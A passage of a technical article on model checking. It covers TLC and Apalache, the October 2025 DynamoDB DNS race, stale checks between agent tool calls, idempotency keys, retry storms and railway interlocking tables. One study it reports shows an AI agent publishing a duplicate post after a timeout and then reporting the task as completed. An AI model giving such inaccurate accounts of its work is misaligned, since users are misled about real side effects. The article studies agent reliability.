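The last column is n!, the largest factor by which symmetry can reduce the number of states. In the Learn TLA+ example with three workers, the reduction comes close to that limit, from 28.4 million states to 4.7 million. The reduction for the volume falls well short of it because each agent there has only two possible conditions and most renamings change nothing.

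The renamings also take time. According to Kuppe, TLC tries all n! of them on each state to find the standard form, so with nine agents it would do 362,880 renamings per state to avoid exploring about ten thousand states. Using symmetry makes checking that model slower. It helps when there are only a few agents and each has many possible conditions.

The agents must also be interchangeable. If one has administrator rights, or the service breaks ties in favour of the lowest agent number, swapping the agents' names changes what can happen, and a symmetry declaration could make TLC skip a faulty state. TLC's symmetry reduction also works only for safety properties, so a user has to turn it off to check `Removed`.

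### Searching with formulas instead of states

A symbolic model checker handles many states at once by describing them with a formula. One method uses binary decision diagrams, compact graphs for deciding whether a pattern of bits belongs to a set. Yu and colleagues chose explicit states for TLC instead because they judged that these worked at least as well for systems whose parts run at their own pace. Symbolic states would also have been hard to keep on disk and would have ruled out more TLA+ specifications.

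Other symbolic checkers pass the question to a solver. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain integers and other data. Apalache, the symbolic checker for TLA+, uses the SMT solver Z3. To ask whether the volume can violate `NoLoss` after exactly k steps, it would build a formula of this form, in which s0 to sk stand for successive states:

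Init(s0) ∧ Next(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ Next(s(k−1), sk) ∧ ¬NoLoss(sk)

Any solution to the formula is a counterexample. For the faulty volume, the formula has no solution when k is 4 or less, and at k = 5 its solution is the sequence that ends with A's deletion. A user who checked only up to four steps would wrongly conclude that the service was safe.

Apalache users have to limit the number of steps but not the version number, because the solver can reason about unbounded integers. Informal Systems' *Apalache vs TLC* gives the example of finding an integer between 0 and 2^32. A solver does this at once, while TLC would have to list some four billion values. According to Quint's *model checkers*, TLC, unlike Apalache, checks executions of any length but needs a small enough set of states.

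Solvers also slow down as models grow. Konnov and colleagues checked their four computers for up to ten steps in less than a minute, but the time rose steeply with more computers or steps. Many projects use both TLC and Apalache. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as complementary and builds both into one system. TLC is the natural first choice for a service like the volume, which has a handful of small variables. Apalache becomes more attractive when the rules involve sums of money or other large numbers.

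### The DynamoDB failure of October 2025

A stale check like the one in the volume example caused one of Amazon's largest recent failures. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer open connections to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. The connection failures lasted almost three hours, but many other Amazon services rely on DynamoDB, and the wider disruption didn't end until 2:20 pm the next day.

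Programs find DynamoDB by name. The domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the network addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps the DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the load balancers for each endpoint, or public name, and the share of traffic each balancer should get. Workers called Enactors apply the plans in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate data centre zones, so that losing one does no harm.

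An Enactor takes the latest plan and checks, once, that it is newer than the plan applied before. It then works through the endpoints one by one. When it has finished, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. On 19 October this happened:

1. An Enactor made its check and then fell far behind, because it had to keep retrying its updates on several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
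3. The fast Enactor began its clean-up. At about the same time, the slow one reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan there with its own old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made, but the answer had changed by the time the Enactor acted, as it had for agent A.

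The Enactors could not repair the damage, because every update failed once the plan was missing. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Amazon then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk that December, cited here from an automatically generated transcript by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors did use locks, one for each endpoint, so only one could update an endpoint at a time. An Enactor that failed to get the lock waited and tried again. Normally all three failed about equally often, but this time one failed repeatedly and fell further behind. When it finally got the lock, it was holding a much older plan than the designers had considered.

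Howard also explained why the system got stuck. Each update saved a pointer to the plan then in use, so that operators could go back to it. Once that plan was deleted, there was nothing to point to, so saving the pointer failed. The update was part of the same transaction, so it failed too, which blocked recovery.

Amazon already used TLA+ for DynamoDB's core replication protocol but had no model of the DNS software. Its engineers built one after the failure, and by Howard's account the original design was correct. Later changes to the code had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made at design time would not have caught the fault, because the fault did not exist yet.

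### Two reconstructions from outside Amazon

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt the race ten days after the failure. The model is written for Spin, a model checker that, like TLC, explores all interleavings. It has one Planner and two Enactors, and one of its invariants is that nobody ever deletes the plan in use:

```
[] (current_plan > 0 -> !plan_deleted[current_plan])
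```

Spin found a violation in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts its clean-up, deleting plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor, which did its check earlier, then applies plan 3. The faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3, so DynamoDB's name no longer resolves to any address. Spin stored 23,201 states in a run with a closely related invariant, which produced essentially the same trace. Younas repaired the model by making the steps involved in the race atomic.

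In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas first asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. In the translation, an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one atomic step. The race disappeared because no Enactor could fall behind another halfway through its work, so no plan could go stale. When Demirbas split the work into three steps (receive, apply and clean up), the violation came back. In the trace, Enactor 1 takes a plan and stalls. Enactor 2 applies a newer plan and cleans up, but Enactor 1's plan is still recent enough to survive. Enactor 2 then applies another plan, Enactor 1 overwrites it with the old one, and Enactor 2's next clean-up deletes the plan in use.

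Both models rest on Amazon's public summary. Younas says that assumptions fill the gaps, and Demirbas built on that work. Neither model describes the locks or the pointer for going back, which Howard explained only later. In the mailing-list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Andrew Helwer doubted that anyone outside the company had enough detail to reproduce the fault. Both modellers also knew in hindsight which race to look for. Their models are good evidence that a model checker finds this kind of race once the steps are in the model, but they can't show that Amazon's engineers would have included those steps.

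Demirbas's first attempt is the more useful warning because nobody chose the coarse step deliberately. An automatic translation introduced it, and the model would have passed every check while the real system still had the fault. A modeller should treat several operations as one step only when something in the running system, such as a transaction or a lock, prevents other callers from acting between them. The model needs a boundary between steps wherever the code waits for a reply.

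### Checks that go stale between an agent's calls

An agent that checks something before acting on it usually does so in two separate calls, and the language model has to read the first result before making the second. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined by hand the correct sequence of calls for each of 66 realistic agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. In 56 of the tasks, an early call read something that a later call assumed was still true, although it could have changed in between.

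They tried three defences. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector caught at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Combining two calls into one tool worked better. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, because the language model no longer had to run in between.

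The paper describes the fused tools as atomic, but they still leave a gap of 0.07 seconds, in which a busy service can handle many other requests. Accidents become much rarer, as they were for the Enactors, until an unusual delay makes the gap long again.

The problem also occurs in other kinds of tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises later work on ten open-source agents that use a web browser. A page can change after an agent plans a click but before it clicks, and this race condition was common and exploitable.

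In an agent interface, a check made in an earlier call doesn't guarantee that the condition still holds when the agent acts. Even if an agent correctly reports that it confirmed the snapshot, the service has to test the condition again in the same atomic step that changes the data. The earlier check is still useful because it keeps the agent from attempting actions that are bound to fail.

### Version checks, locks and leases

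With a version check, the caller tells the service which version it has looked at, and the service acts only if that version is still the latest. The approval in the volume example already works this way, and writes could too. If agent B read version 7 and sends back a changed file, the service can refuse the write when another agent has created version 8 in the meantime, no matter how long B took. A similar comparison inside each Route 53 transaction would have stopped the slow Enactor from overwriting a newer plan with an older one.

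Comparing version numbers can waste work. An agent may spend ten minutes preparing a change and learn only at the end that the change is out of date, and if many agents write to the same volume, most of their attempts may fail. The version number must also change whenever anything the decision depends on changes. If permissions can change without a new version, the comparison won't detect the change.

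A lock avoids the wasted work by making others wait. If agent A locks the volume before looking at it and holds the lock until the deletion is done, no one else can change the volume in between. But the others must wait while a language model composes its next call, and if the agent never finishes, they may wait forever. The lock also has to be taken before the check. The slow Enactor held the lock when it applied its old plan, but it had made its check before getting the lock.

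A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that disappears can't block the volume for good. But an agent can stall, lose its lease without noticing and carry on as if it still held it, so the service has to check the lease in the same atomic step as the action. The Enactors' locks were leases, each stored as a DNS record with the holder's name and an expiry time. According to the transcript by Kazuya, every batch of changes began by deleting the record, using the exact values the Enactor had saved, and creating it again. If another Enactor had taken over, the deletion failed and Route 53 rejected the whole batch, so the deletion served as a version check on the lease.

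For safety, the version check is the first remedy to build because it works no matter how slow or forgetful the caller is. Locks and leases are worth adding when refused attempts waste too much work.

Leases can also cause trouble when there are many holders. In the same failure, the software that manages Amazon's EC2 servers held a lease on each physical machine and had to renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while it was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the software had so many leases to set up again that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing machines, and they did not have every lease back in place until 5:28 am.

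## Retries after a lost reply

Even if every step on a service is atomic, the caller may never learn that its step took place. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund $100 for order 1234, and no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request was lost, the service paid the refund but the reply was lost, or the request is still in a queue and the service will pay in a minute or two.

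*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle lost replies. The study ran nine language models through 25,930 episodes on six simulated services that sometimes failed. It distinguishes five hidden outcomes of a request: it never ran, it ran, it will run later, it ran in part, or it ran twice.

### A model of an unreliable network

The rule for the refund service is that it refunds each order at most once. A few lines of TLA+ describe one order and a network that can lose, delay or repeat messages:

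```
Init == /\ net = 0
        /\ paid = 0
        /\ answered = FALSE

Send == /\ answered = FALSE
        /\ net' = net + 1
        /\ UNCHANGED <<paid, answered>>

Duplicate == /\ net > 0
             /\ net' = net + 1
             /\ UNCHANGED <<paid, answered>>

Refund == /\ net > 0
          /\ net' = net - 1
          /\ paid' = paid + 1
          /\ answered' \in {answered, TRUE}

OneRefund == paid <= 1
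```

`net` is the number of copies of the request in transit, `paid` is the number of $100 refunds the service has made for the order, and `answered` records whether the caller has a reply. The last line of `Refund` either sets `answered` to true or leaves it unchanged, and the second case represents a lost reply. Lost requests need no separate action because nothing forces a copy to arrive, so a lost copy is one that stays in `net` forever. A delay is any number of other steps between `Send` and `Refund`.

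The caller may send again at any time until it has an answer, so the model covers timeouts of every length. TLC finds a violation of `OneRefund` in four steps:

| Step | `net` | `paid` | `answered` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 0 | 0 | FALSE |
| `Send` | 1 | 0 | FALSE |
| `Refund`, reply lost | 0 | 1 | FALSE |
| `Send` (the retry) | 1 | 1 | FALSE |
| `Refund` | 0 | 2 | TRUE |

Each refund uses up one copy of the request, so no shorter trace exists. TLC could instead report two sends followed by two refunds, where the original request was only slow. `Duplicate` changes the state exactly as a retry does, so the customer can get $200 even if the caller never retries.

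Many client libraries retry like this without reporting it to the calling program. When Li added such automatic retries beneath the language model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Adding the guard `paid = 0` to `Refund` is a simple repair for this particular rule. Li's simulated billing service has such a guard and rejects a second refund of the same charge. But the retrying agent then learns only that the order already has a refund, not whether its own request or another agent's succeeded. Many actions can also be validly requested more than once. An agent may want two identical servers, for example, so the service needs some way to distinguish a retry from a new request.

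### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the service performs it at most once, however many times it arrives. Under the draft internet standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), the client creates the key, preferably as a long random identifier. The client has to create it before the first attempt and send the same key with every retry.

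A service can't always identify a retry by checking whether two requests are identical. Malcolm Featonby, an Amazon engineer, gives the example of EC2, where a customer may want two servers of the same kind. A key lets the caller indicate whether the second request is a retry or a request for another server.

In an agent, either the language model or the code around it can manage the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives reason to prefer the code. In its tests, models were shown a timed-out operation with its valid key and, in some prompts, a useless extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

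When a request arrives, the service looks up its key. If the key is new, the service performs the action and stores the key with the reply. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* advises using transactions or similar controls so that recording the key and making the change are atomic. In the model, that changes `Refund` to:

```
Refund == /\ net > 0
          /\ net' = net - 1
          /\ seen' = TRUE
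          /\ paid' = IF seen THEN paid ELSE paid + 1
          /\ answered' \in {answered, TRUE}
```

The new variable `seen` starts as false, and the other actions don't change it. One true-or-false value is enough because every copy of the request carries the same key. The first copy to arrive raises `paid` to 1 and later copies leave it at 1, so `OneRefund` holds.

The response to a repeated request depends on when it arrives and what it contains. If the original request has finished, Jena and colleagues say the service should give an answer consistent with that result. If the original is still running, the service should return a conflict error, and the client can resend the same request later. If a request reuses the key with different contents, the service should reject it.

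Services differ in what they return to a retry after the original request has finished. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* specifies that the first version of its interface returns the saved reply word for word, even if that reply was a server error. An agent that keeps getting the same error may try a new key, which removes the protection against repeating the action. Stripe's second version tries to complete the failed work instead. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* describes a retry that succeeds without repeating the action but may return newer information, for example that a server has finished starting.

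Services keep keys for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. EC2 keeps them for as long as the server exists and a while afterwards. Once Stripe has removed a key, it treats a request with that key as new. An agent that pauses overnight for a human's approval can outlast a 30-minute window, so a refund service should keep the guard on the order in addition to the key, because the order's record usually outlasts the key.

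### Recording the key in a separate step

Suppose the service pays the refund but crashes before recording the key. It then treats the retry as a new request and pays again. If the service instead records the key first and crashes before paying, it answers the retry as though it had paid, and the customer gets nothing. `OneRefund` holds in that case, and only a liveness property would reveal the fault.

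Two copies that arrive close together can cause a double refund without any crash:

| Step | Key on record | `paid` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 1 looks up the key and finds nothing | no | 0 |
| Copy 2 looks up the key and finds nothing | no | 0 |
| The service pays for copy 1 | no | 1 |
| The service pays for copy 2 | no | 2 |

This is the same stale check as in the volume example. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends looking up the key, running the operation and then recording the result, with a conditional write so that two retries can't both create a record. If a service follows that order literally, both retries can pay the refund before either writes a record. The conditional write prevents a double refund only if the service makes it before paying, with the record marked as in progress.

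A worker may then die and leave its record marked as in progress forever. AWS's Powertools library for Java deals with this by storing a time limit in the record. If the record is still in progress after that time, the next request runs the operation again. But the first run may have paid the refund just before the time limit, in which case the second run pays it again.

The problem is harder when another company's system moves the money, because no database transaction can include both the payment and the key. In *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, Brandur splits the work into local transactions and makes the outside call between them. Each transaction saves a recovery point with the key, and a retry resumes from the last recovery point. If the service crashes after the outside payment but before saving the next recovery point, the retry may repeat the payment call.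 Repeating the call is safe only if the payment company also accepts a key and the service sends the same key both times.

### The verify-before-retry study

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper between the language model and its tools. It is meant to handle four kinds of failure:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service has started or even finished the action, but the agent gets no reply.
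- **Delayed visibility:** the action succeeded, but a read soon afterwards still returns the old data.
- **Partial success:** only some of the effects took place, and the reply may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent last read it.

The wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the action with an idempotency key. A clear success or failure ends the call.
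2. If the result is ambiguous, it waits and then runs a verifier, a read-only check of whether the intended result now holds.
3. If the verifier returns "true", the wrapper reports success. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper goes round again. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the action again with the same key.
4. After a set number of rounds, it reports failure.

A programmer has to write a verifier for each action. The one for invoices checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a partial success can leave a row without them. The experiments allowed one retry. With that limit, the printed algorithm would send the retry and report failure without reading the reply, so the experiments presumably used different code.

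Both tasks took place in a simulated environment, with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as the model. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. At the low fault level the chance of a timeout was 5%, and at the high level it was 35%, with the other failures also becoming more common. The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Mansoor and colleagues ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, which makes 300 runs:

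| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
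| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The paper reports a significant reduction in duplicates in every setting, but two of the six p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Task success improved significantly only on the customer task at the high fault level.

The wrapper could reach 100% success while producing duplicates in 20% of runs because the published success condition for the customer task covers only the customer's status and activation time. A run can therefore count as a success even if the customer gets two welcome messages.

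A separate experiment on the customer task at the medium level compared three methods. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. A wrapper that checked but never retried had 80% success and 20% duplicates, and the full wrapper had 72% and 28%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from checking. The remaining duplicates are odd, because a retry with the same key shouldn't create any if the service honours keys. Mansoor and colleagues don't explain them. The simulated tools may have ignored the keys, or the model may have made a new tool call that was given a new key.

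The baseline is also weak because its instructions ruled out checking before a retry. Li tried a similar verify-before-retry wrapper on models that were free to check for themselves. With the wrapper, the share of faulty episodes in which everything happened exactly once stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. For the weakest of the four models compared, it rose from 59% to 62%.

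### Testing the wrapper's key

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key like this:

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and in practice any change to the inputs changes the code. The time bucket is the time rounded to some interval, whose length the paper doesn't give. A key computed again in a later time bucket will therefore be different. This could happen if the wrapper reports failure and the agent calls the tool again, or if the program restarts. Retries inside the wrapper avoid the problem because they reuse the original key. The experiments didn't test these cases, but the problem follows from the formula.

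With five-minute buckets, an agent might request the refund at 12:04:50, have its program crash, and request it again at 12:05:10. The second request falls in the next bucket and gets a new key, so the customer is refunded twice and gets $200. If the first request comes at a random moment, a retry d seconds later falls in a new bucket with probability d/w, where w is the bucket length in seconds and d is less than w. For a 20-second gap and five-minute buckets, that is 1 in 15.

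Two agents given the same refund task always get different keys, because the agent's name is part of the hash. Even a single agent may produce a new key if the request has a free-text field, since a language model may word the reason for a refund differently the second time.

The formula can also give separate requests the same key. If an agent orders two identical servers within one bucket, the service starts only one. Shorter buckets make this less likely but cause more retries to be treated as new requests, so no bucket length avoids both errors.

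AWS's guidance for agents uses a hash of the workflow's ID, the task type and the request body. Leaving out the time and the agent's name removes some of these faults:

| Case | Mansoor and colleagues' key | AWS's key | "refund" plus order number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry in a later time bucket | new key, second refund | same key | same key |
| Two agents with the same refund | different keys, two refunds | same key only within one workflow | same key |
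| Two genuine identical requests | same key within a bucket | same key within a workflow | cannot arise, as the rule allows one refund per order |

The best key for the refund comes from the rule, for example `refund-1234`. If the business allowed several refunds per order, each would need its own number. Someone should assign that number when they decide on the refund, before any agent tries to pay it.

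### A request that arrives after the check

A verifier can be right when it answers "false" and still lead to a double refund:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | The agent requests the refund, and the request gets stuck in a queue |
| 12:00:30 | The wrapper's call times out |
| 12:00:35 | The verifier reads the order, finds no refund and returns "false" |
| 12:00:36 | The wrapper sends the request again, and the service pays $100 |
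| 12:01:30 | The original request arrives, and the service pays another $100 |

If both requests carry the same key and the service honours it, the request that arrives second has no effect. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that without keys a "small window" for duplicates remains. Li proves that no amount of checking can eliminate it. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within some time T when the original request is lost. It must then resend the request before T. If the original is only slow and arrives after T, every check until it arrives gives the same result as if it were lost, so the agent resends the request and both take effect.

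In the experiments, agents repeatedly created duplicates when a request was delayed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post, got a timeout, checked the list of recent posts, found nothing and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed. The six strongest models produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was late. Li injected these faults deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often requests arrive late in practice.

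Waiting before the check works if the delay has a known limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave 84% exactly-once success and took 50 simulated minutes per episode. With idempotency keys on every action and a wrapper that attached them, success reached 94% and episodes took 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The failures came from first attempts without a key and from two retries in which the agent had changed the key.

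Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request had no effect and can no longer have one. An ordinary "not found" doesn't meet the second condition.

### Retry storms

An idempotency key makes a retry harmless to the customer's account, but the service still has to receive each retry, look up the key and reply. A service that can handle 100 requests a second might normally get 90, with each client retrying up to three times after a timeout. If the service pauses for a few seconds, a backlog builds up and every request starts to time out. The 90 new requests a second then become as many as 360. The service spends its time on requests whose callers have already given up, so the timeouts continue long after the pause. If every request keeps using all four attempts, the load drops below capacity only when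 fewer than 25 new requests arrive each second.

Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call this a metastable failure. An event such as an overload or the emptying of a cache pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the event ends. Operators may have to cut the load far below normal before the system recovers. The backlog of EC2 leases in October 2025, which cleared only after engineers limited incoming work, fits this pattern. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. They write that most systems whose clients retry on a timeout are susceptible to them, yet the advice to "retry N times on timeout" is still common.

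Agents that retry after every refusal could overload a service whose model passes every check, because safety and liveness properties reveal little about overload. The safety property `OneRefund` holds during a retry storm because the service never refunds an order twice, and a liveness property sets no deadline for an answer. Refused calls are stuttering steps, so they don't appear in a specification like the volume's.

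Waiting longer between retries, known as backoff, reduces load only in some cases. Brooker (2022) points out that it works for a few clients that each handle one request at a time, because they send less when they back off. With many independent clients the load stays high, because new ones keep arriving and sending requests with no signal that the others are waiting. By the same reasoning, backoff should reduce the load from a fixed team of agents but do little for a system that starts a new agent for every incoming task.

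Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, favours limiting retries with a token bucket. In a common version, each retry removes one token and each success adds a tenth of a token. Once the bucket is empty, there can be at most one retry for every ten successes, and retries stop almost completely when nothing succeeds.

Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses discrete-event simulation to study overload. A simulator keeps a list of future events with their times, repeatedly processes the earliest, and adds the events that follow from it, often after random delays. Some of AWS's tools reuse existing TLA+ or P models. A simulation can estimate how long requests take and whether the system recovers after a pause, but unlike a model checker, it doesn't cover every order of events. Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage and the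 modelling takes substantial resources. A simulation also needs a rule for what callers do after a timeout or a refusal. Engineers can read that rule in a client library's code, but they have to measure how a language model behaves.

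## Railway control tables and how they are checked

To send a train through a station, a signaller asks the interlocking for a route. The interlocking grants or refuses it, much as the volume service does when an agent asks to delete. Engineers write the guard for each route in a control table, and researchers have run model checkers on these tables since the 1990s. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi et al., 2026) cites a survey of 328 papers on formal methods in railways. About two fifths of the studies concerned interlockings, and roughly half used model checking.

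### One row read as a guard

Points are movable rails where a track divides. In the normal position they let a train carry on in its current direction, and in the reverse position they send it onto another track. Signals tell drivers to proceed or stop. A track circuit detects whether a section of track is clear or occupied. A route is the series of sections from one signal to the next.

Winter and Robinson (2002), in *Modelling Large Railway Interlockings and Model Checking Small Ones*, worked with Queensland Rail on the layout at Helensvale. One row of its control table covers the route `he2_1m`, from signal he2 to signal ng8:

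| Column | Entry for `he2_1m` |
| --- | --- |
| Tracks clear | HE1BT, HE1AT, HE2AT, HE2BT, HE2CT, NG7BT, NG7AT, NG8AT |
| Points locked normal | p500 |
| Routes normal (unset) | `he3_1s`, `he1_1m`, `he1_2m`, `ng5_1m`, `ng7_1m` |
| Route holding against `ng5_1m` and `ng7_1m` | while a train occupies any section from HE1BT to NG7AT |

The interlocking may set the route only if all eight sections are clear, points p500 are in the normal position, and none of the five conflicting routes is set. The interlocking can release a route's lock while a train is still on the route, so the route-holding column keeps `ng7_1m`, which runs the opposite way over the same track, unavailable until the train has moved on. The other conflicting routes have shorter holding entries.

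The same guard serves every route, with the table supplying the sets. In TLA+ notation it looks like this:

```
Guard(r) ==
  /\ request = r
  /\ \A t \in tracksClear[r]   : track[t] = "clear"
  /\ \A p \in pointsNormal[r]  : point[p] = "normal"
  /\ \A p \in pointsReverse[r] : point[p] = "reverse"
  /\ \A q \in routesUnset[r]   : lock[q] = "free"
  /\ \A q \in routesSet[r]     : lock[q] = "set"
  /\ \A h \in heldAgainst[r]   : /\ lock[h.route] = "free"
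                                 /\ used[h.route] >= h.stage
```

The last condition, for route holding, requires any train on another route whose row lists `r` to have travelled far enough. Winter and Robinson wrote their version as an abstract state machine, a notation built from similar guarded rules, and a tool translated it for the symbolic model checker NuSMV.

### Putting trains into the model

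Winter and Robinson added moving trains to their model so that they could state the properties in terms of accidents. A model of the table alone could show that the interlocking never sets two conflicting routes together, but this result would depend on the table's own list of conflicts, which might be wrong.

The signaller in their model can request or cancel any route at any step, just as an agent in the volume's specification can attempt any call. The trains are far more restricted. A stationary train occupies one section and a moving train at most two. At each step, either the front or the rear of a moving train advances to the next section. The model leaves out speed and assumes that trains always stop at a red signal.

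All the rules fire together, so a train can move in the same step that the interlocking sets a route. The track circuits report each movement one step late, which Winter and Robinson consider fairly realistic. The table therefore has to be safe even when the interlocking's information is slightly out of date.

The no-collision property is that two trains, called CR and FS, never occupy the same section. In computation tree logic (CTL), the temporal logic that NuSMV uses here, it is:

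```
AG ( ( front(CR) = undef
       | (front(CR) != front(FS) & front(CR) != rear(FS)) )
   & ( rear(CR) = undef
       | (rear(CR) != front(FS) & rear(CR) != rear(FS)) ) )
```

`AG` means "in every reachable state", and `undef` is the position of a train that has left the layout. The no-derailment property is that points never move under a train. If `trainOn(p)` stands for the condition that the front or rear of either train is on the section containing points `p`, the formula for points in the normal position shortens to:

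```
AG ( trainOn(p) & pointset(p) = setN
     -> AX (pointset(p) = setN) )
```

`AX` means "in every possible next state", and a matching formula covers the reverse position. The no-collision property is an invariant, while the no-derailment property relates two consecutive states, as does the rule that the volume's version number never decreases.

Both are safety properties. Winter and Robinson didn't check liveness, because a signaller who makes unhelpful requests can easily stop all progress. The volume has the same problem with agents that never request a deletion.

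### Results at Helensvale

The first version of the model could handle only very small layouts. With the agreement of the railway's engineers, Winter and Robinson merged sections that always appear together in the table, so the five sections from HE2AT to NG7AT became one. They also left out approach locking, which stops the interlocking from changing a route already set for a train until it is safe to do so. Their check therefore can't find mistakes in the approach-locking entries.

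Even after these changes, the whole layout exceeded the computer's memory. It had 24 routes, 16 signals, 18 merged tracks and 4 points. They cut it into three parts, following these rules:

- Each end of a part lies just behind a signal that faces into it, so that trains can enter the part safely.
- The model of a part includes every route that lies even partly inside it.
- Every route, together with its opposing route, lies completely inside at least one part, which means that the parts must overlap.

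NuSMV checked each part within an hour. Winter and Robinson conclude that the whole layout is safe if every part is. They do not prove this step, but argue that it matches the way railway engineers already divide layouts.

To see whether the method would catch a mistake, they removed one section, HE2AT, from the route-holding entry against `ng5_1m` and `ng7_1m`. NuSMV found a head-on collision in less than 20 minutes. These are the main states in its trace:

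| State | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Signal he2 is green for train FS, and the signaller asks to cancel the route |
| 9 | FS enters HE1BT, the interlocking releases `he2_1m`, and the signal returns to red |
| 14 | FS is standing on HE2AT, the section missing from the entry |
| 19 | Signal ng7 turns green for train CR, which is coming the other way |
| 26 | Both trains enter the next section and collide |

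But the trace appeared only because they had deleted the "tracks clear" column. With it, the interlocking would have refused `ng7_1m` anyway, because FS was standing on one of the sections that had to be clear. In a model with such simple trains, the two columns prevent the same collisions, so each can hide a mistake in the other. A successful check of the full table shows that the modelled trains don't collide, but some entries may still be wrong. A hidden mistake becomes dangerous if someone later changes the entry that masked it.

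In *Verifying the accuracy of interlocking tables for railway signalling systems*, Celebi and Kaymakci (2016) ran a similar test on a metro station in Istanbul. They removed one conflicting route from one row of the table, and NuSMV found a collision in the fifth state of the trace.

In both experiments the researchers knew what they had broken. An industrial study in the conference programme of RSSRail (2025) is better evidence that such methods find real mistakes. The study applied Dafny, a tool that tries to prove programs correct, to the software that chooses signal colours. The proof failed, and manual inspection of the failure revealed actual bugs. The proof still failed after these were corrected, and a model checker working on a reduced model found further violations. Dafny had reported only that it couldn't prove the property, whereas the model checker produced traces that people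 could follow.

Traces aren't always so readable. Eriksson (2026) notes in *Why does it fail?* that a counterexample from a SAT solver can contain thousands or millions of true-or-false values. The paper's method selects the few that matter most to the failure and translates them back into railway terms, such as an occupied section or a conflicting route.

### How large an interlocking can be

In *Model Checking Interlocking Control Tables*, Ferrari, Magnani and colleagues (2011) tried to determine the largest size of interlocking that general-purpose model checkers could handle. They concluded that checking was feasible for small interlockings but not for medium or large ones.

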